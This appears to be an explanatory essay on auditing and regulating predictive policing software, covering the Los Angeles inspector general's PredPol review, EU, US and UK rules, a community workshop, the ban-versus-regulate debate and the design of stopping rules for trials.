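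Inspectors general are more independent but often report late. Chicago's inspector general published its criticisms after the police had ended their person-based programme. Journalists and academics are more independent still, but they depend on what others release, and most of The Markup's records requests produced little. At the workshop, Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, recommended that buyers require external audits and also allow audits that nobody commissioned. Buyers should insist on this before signing the contract. Small police forces may struggle to do so because few have staff who understand the technical terms, and Bueermann suggested that the federal government write model agreements for them.

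American courts are unlikely to provide a regular check. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, explained in the National Academies proceedings that judges consider all the circumstances when deciding whether an officer had reasonable suspicion. The Supreme Court has refused to define that standard as a numerical probability, so an officer can combine a forecast with a tip and an observation without anyone asking how accurate the forecast was. Residents of Pasco County ended an abusive programme by suing, but only after it had run for 13 years.

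A court may also examine a police force's written policy instead of its results. In April 2026 the High Court in London rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's rules for live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, the court found that the policy constrained officers enough to meet human rights law. Such a ruling shows that the written rules are adequate, but an auditor would still need to check whether officers follow them.

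Residents can influence the choices that are hardest to reverse, such as which crime the system targets. Charlotte Gill, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the workshop that police should involve residents before buying a system. Her review of community policing programmes found that most involved residents only passively. For example, officers might knock on doors to ask about safety but then design the response themselves.

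Residents had a larger role in Newark, New Jersey. Researchers mapped gun violence with risk terrain modelling, and community members interviewed the owners and customers of corner shops where it was concentrated. The project then installed street lighting, and some violent crimes fell. There was no comparison area, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the lights. The project does show that residents can use a forecast to support measures other than police patrols.

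### What the Los Angeles inspector general could not find out

In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the LAPD, asked its inspector general to examine three data-driven programmes, including PredPol. The inspector general's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) came out the following March, eight years after the department first used PredPol. By then the LAPD was using it to forecast thefts of and from vehicles, and the company was supplying the software free.

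The inspector general first tried to find out how long officers spent in the forecast boxes. One LAPD system relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and left, and another tracked their cars by GPS. The two systems gave very different totals for 2018.

| Police area | Hours according to officers' codes | Hours according to GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Devonshire | 3,877 | 901 |
| Harbor | 9 | 373 |

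Because of these differences, the inspector general did not compare patrol time with crime area by area. Any ratio of police to crime would have depended on which system the auditor relied on. The officers' codes suggested that patrol time across the city had risen by 41% in a year while vehicle crime fell by 3%. There was no comparison group to show whether crime would have fallen anyway.

The GPS data also had faults. In January 2019 they showed 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes, but the two boxes with the most patrol time both contained police facilities. Five visits appeared to last more than ten hours, although the officers' logs showed they were answering calls elsewhere. The same kind of error affected a separate programme of patrol zones, where up to a third of the recorded hours came from cars parked at police buildings.

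Because most PredPol visits lasted less than a minute, the inspector general concluded that their effect on residents seemed limited. That is reasonable for a typical box, but 195 visits lasted more than an hour, and the data did not show what officers did during them or whether the forecast had sent them there. The inspector general therefore could not tell whether residents of a few heavily visited boxes were over-policed.

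The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General recommended that the LAPD keep police buildings out of the boxes, reconcile the two systems, publish regular figures and seek independent evaluations. It did not say what result should lead the department to stop. Within a month of the review, the chief, Michel Moore, planned to scrap the person-based programme (Police Magazine, 2019). He acted more slowly on PredPol, announcing changes seven months after the review (GovTech, *LAPD Changing Data-Driven Program for Crime Prediction*), and the LAPD kept the software until 2020. The missing evidence therefore led first to better record-keeping and only later to an end to the forecasts.

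*Illusion of AI neutrality* (Butt, 2026) argues that Canadian police use similar crime prediction tools without any formal, government-led audits of their effects on racial discrimination. The article also points out that homicides in Los Angeles fell by 19% in 2025, after the LAPD had dropped PredPol. But the LAPD used PredPol for vehicle crime and had abandoned it five years earlier, so the fall in homicides is not evidence about the software.

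### What the law requires in late 2026

The strictest rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which has banned some crime forecasts about individuals since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit an offence. A score based only on a man's address, debts and type of car would be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system may still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Chicago's list, which used arrests and shootings, would have been harder to classify under the ban than a score based on address, debts and type of car.

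About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions, and that responsibility for enforcing them was split among many bodies. The European Commission has published guidelines on what the prohibitions cover, but they are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

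Person-based systems that the ban does not cover generally count as "high-risk". So does software that estimates how much danger a domestic abuse victim is in, because, as the European Commission notes, a flawed score can leave victims exposed to further abuse. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, checks for bias in their data, and monitoring once in use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

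Systems on the market before that date get more time to comply, as long as their design does not change significantly. The original Act set August 2030 as the deadline for older systems that public authorities use. A police force that buys a scoring tool in 2027 may therefore have almost three more years before the full duties apply.

The larger gap is that the EU's AI Act follows the advice to forecast places instead of people, but sets very few requirements for forecasts of places. Its list of high-risk police uses covers scores for likely victims and offenders, lie detectors, tools for weighing evidence and the profiling of suspects. A forecast of burglary by grid cell is none of these, so it appears to fall outside both the Act's ban and its high-risk duties.

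A change in 2026 helps with auditing maps by allowing police or vendors, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. The European Union regulation mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a feedback loop. It makes these checks optional.

In the United States, the main federal rules bind federal agencies. The Department of Justice wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) for President Biden under a 2023 executive order. The report, which has a chapter on predictive policing, describes a March 2024 White House memo that required federal agencies to assess the impact of their AI systems, test them in real conditions, have them independently evaluated and consult affected communities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a new memo replaced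 the 2024 memo in April 2025.

The 2025 memo requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, and stop using it if it does not meet minimum standards. In principle this covers the Border Patrol's analysis of drivers, unless an exemption for national security systems applies. It does not cover the local officers who pull the drivers over, or a city police force that buys patrol software with its own money. Several workshop speakers wanted the federal government to influence local police by limiting its grants to systems that come with evaluations and audits.

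British police have guidance rather than binding rules. The *AI Playbook for Policing*, which the National Police Chiefs' Council published in 2025, tells forces to work out which groups a tool could affect differently and to cover race in their evaluations. Jorgensen and colleagues say it offers little help on how to do this. Central government departments must publish records of how and why they use algorithms. Police forces do not have to, and by 2025 they had published only two.

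| Rule | Does it bind local police? | Practice it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Yes | Forecasting places, not people | Scores that also use facts about crimes |
| EU high-risk duties | From December 2027 | Checking data for bias, monitoring use | Ordinary hot spot maps |
| US federal memo | No | Testing before use, monitoring | City and county police |
| UK playbook | No | Measuring effects by race | How to do the measuring |
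| UK transparency records | No | Telling the public what police use | Whether the system works |

None of these rules appears to limit how many patrols a forecast can trigger or to require police to correct for unreported crime. A force could follow all of them and still send three quarters of its burglary patrols to Hillside.

### Where thirty people drew the line

Laws leave many choices to police, and Jorgensen and colleagues tested one way to involve other people in those choices. They held a one-day workshop in Britain with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics. About half of the participants belonged to ethnic minorities. Participants discussed 13 uses of AI in mixed groups, focusing particularly on racial bias, and changed groups after lunch so that the same people would not dominate.

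Each group received an information sheet on every use and rated the use green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). Three groups recorded a rating for hot spot mapping, and all three chose amber. Participants liked the idea of planning where to send resources but objected to using arrests as the main input and to treating more arrests as a goal. They also worried that crime would move elsewhere. They wanted police to share the maps with other services and, in one comment, asked for a "balance between public health and justice approaches".

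Scores that predict whether someone will reoffend did far worse. All four groups that rated them chose red, because participants objected to the idea itself and not just to how police might carry it out. Two groups rated scores for likely victims red, and three rated them amber. These ratings broadly match the case for forecasting places rather than people. However, they give less support to an exception for domestic abuse victims than the evidence that officers predict poorly does.

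The sheet on hot spot mapping had already warned participants about arrest data, feedback loops and uneven reporting, so not all their concerns were independent. The researchers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial equality, so people who refuse to work with the police were missing. One participant also noted the lack of young people. Contract work for the Metropolitan Police funded one researcher's time.

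Jorgensen and colleagues say it would be a misuse of their work to cite it as support for adopting a technology, or as proof that a force has consulted the public. The amber rating for hot spot maps therefore sets out conditions without endorsing the maps. The groups did not put numbers on those conditions. For example, they agreed that police should not aim for more arrests, but did not agree on how large an increase would be unacceptable.

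### Ban forecasts or regulate them?

Some people think no conditions would be enough. Butt reports that when Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020, its mayor, Justin Cummings, said the technology could be "disproportionately biased against people of colour". Amnesty International argued for a ban in Britain in 2025.

Jumana Musa, of the US association of criminal defence lawyers, argued more broadly at the National Academies workshop that over-policing is a structural problem that better software can't solve. She also argued that spending on forecasts takes money from housing, health care and social services. In her view, even an accurate and fair algorithm could make things worse by making an unjust institution more efficient. Corrections for reporting rates or feedback loops don't answer this argument, because it doesn't depend on flaws in the data.

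The best argument against banning the software is that commanders would still have to send officers somewhere, and they would use the same crime records along with their own hunches. Joh told the workshop that people should compare forecasts with this alternative, not with an ideal. In the Los Angeles trial, the racial mix of arrests was almost the same whether officers followed the algorithm's map or the analyst's, which suggests that banning only the algorithm would have changed little there. Software can also record where it sent officers, while decisions based on hunches usually leave no record.

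That reply is weaker if a city spends the money it saves on something that works better, or if officers use the forecast as an excuse for stops they would not otherwise have made. Nobody appears to have measured how patrols, stops or crime changed in Santa Cruz after the ban.

Other speakers at the workshop preferred to regulate forecasts. Jens Ludwig, an economist at the University of Chicago, said that dismissing data-driven policing completely would be a lost opportunity, since data have improved medicine and education. He and several others called for a body like the US Food and Drug Administration to weigh the benefits and harms of police technology before forces use it. Ferguson's conditions for place-based forecasts were democratic approval, policies written in advance, and audits that give the community a say.

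A national regulator could keep useless products off the market and pay for large trials that a single city can't afford. But unlike a drug, which works in much the same way whoever prescribes it, a forecast has effects that depend on what officers do with it. The regulator would therefore have to approve the patrol plan along with the software, then check that police follow the plan.

The strongest objection to regulated use is that these conditions mostly do not exist. The United States has no such regulator, the European duties have been delayed, and the LAPD could not say reliably how long its officers had spent in the boxes. Until oversight improves, residents bear the harm. Ferguson pointed out that people in high-crime communities were among the first to see the problems, so they have reason to doubt a promise that the next version will be different.

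A city could prohibit crime forecasts by default and allow a trial for a fixed period once the police have working patrol logs, records of stops and an independent evaluator. Police who can't provide these are not ready to use the system, however accurate the software is.

### What a stopping rule needs

A time-limited trial needs a rule for ending it that names a measure, a threshold, a date and someone with the power to act. A city worried about extra stops could use the following rule.

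| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Stops in forecast boxes, compared with similar boxes that get no forecast patrols |
| Threshold | Continue only if the data rule out an increase of more than 20% |
| Date | Twelve months after the patrols begin |
| Power to act | The city council; the contract ends unless it votes to renew |

The threshold and the date have to fit the size of the city. With 15 stops a week in the comparison boxes, a year is long enough for this threshold if stops occur independently of each other. But if they come in clusters that triple the variance, the trial needs nearly two years, and a council with a one-year limit would often end a harmless programme.

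Under the opposite rule, which would stop a programme only when the data prove an increase, a harmful programme could continue for years in a small city because the data there would rarely prove anything. Statistics can't settle whether it is worse to stop a harmless programme or to continue a harmful one. A council may want proof of harm before it ends patrols if it sees them mainly as protection, or proof of safety before it lets them continue if its residents have already suffered years of needless searches.

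Checking too often causes another problem. Suppose a council checks the figures every month and ends the patrols whenever stops pass a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the patrols have no effect and each month is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The council could decide once a year instead. If it wants monthly checks, it could lower the chance of a false alarm to about 0.4% per check, which keeps the chance of one over the year near 5%. It should also be able to suspend the patrols immediately after a serious abuse, without waiting for a statistical test.

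The rule has to cover missing and contradictory data. In Los Angeles, the forecasts continued even though the two sets of patrol hours disagreed. If missing or contradictory records counted as a failed test, the police would have a strong reason to keep good records. The evaluator should check early, perhaps after the first month, that the logs work, so the force has time to fix them.

A single measure can also miss other failures. A programme could pass a test on stops while giving a low-reporting district too little protection, so the council might add a minimum ratio of police to crime, with crime estimated under a range of plausible reporting rates. The software might also be harmless but useless, so the council could require it to predict more crime than a simple forecast based on a one-year count of past crimes, tested on boxes and days without forecast patrols. Each extra test increases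 the chance of a false alarm, so two or three well-chosen measures are better than a long list.

The decision to stop a system should rest with someone who would not be embarrassed by its failure. A police chief who bought the system and promised results has a reason to ask for another year. An inspector general is more independent but can usually only make recommendations. A council or police commission is better placed to decide, particularly if the contract ends automatically unless its members vote in public to renew it.

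No police force appears to have adopted a stopping rule with all four parts for crime forecasts. Chicago's programme had an end date only because its federal grant ran out. The LAPD had a measure of success for PredPol, fewer vehicle crimes, but published no threshold below which it would stop using the system. The US memo on high-impact AI comes close to such a rule. It requires agencies to stop using systems that don't meet its standards, but it doesn't bind city police.

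The nearest example involves live facial recognition rather than crime prediction. Essex Police, in England, commissioned outside researchers to test its system and paused it in March 2026 after the researchers found that it performed significantly differently for Black people, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. There is no sign that the force had decided beforehand how large a difference would lead to a pause, so another force with the same result could have carried on.
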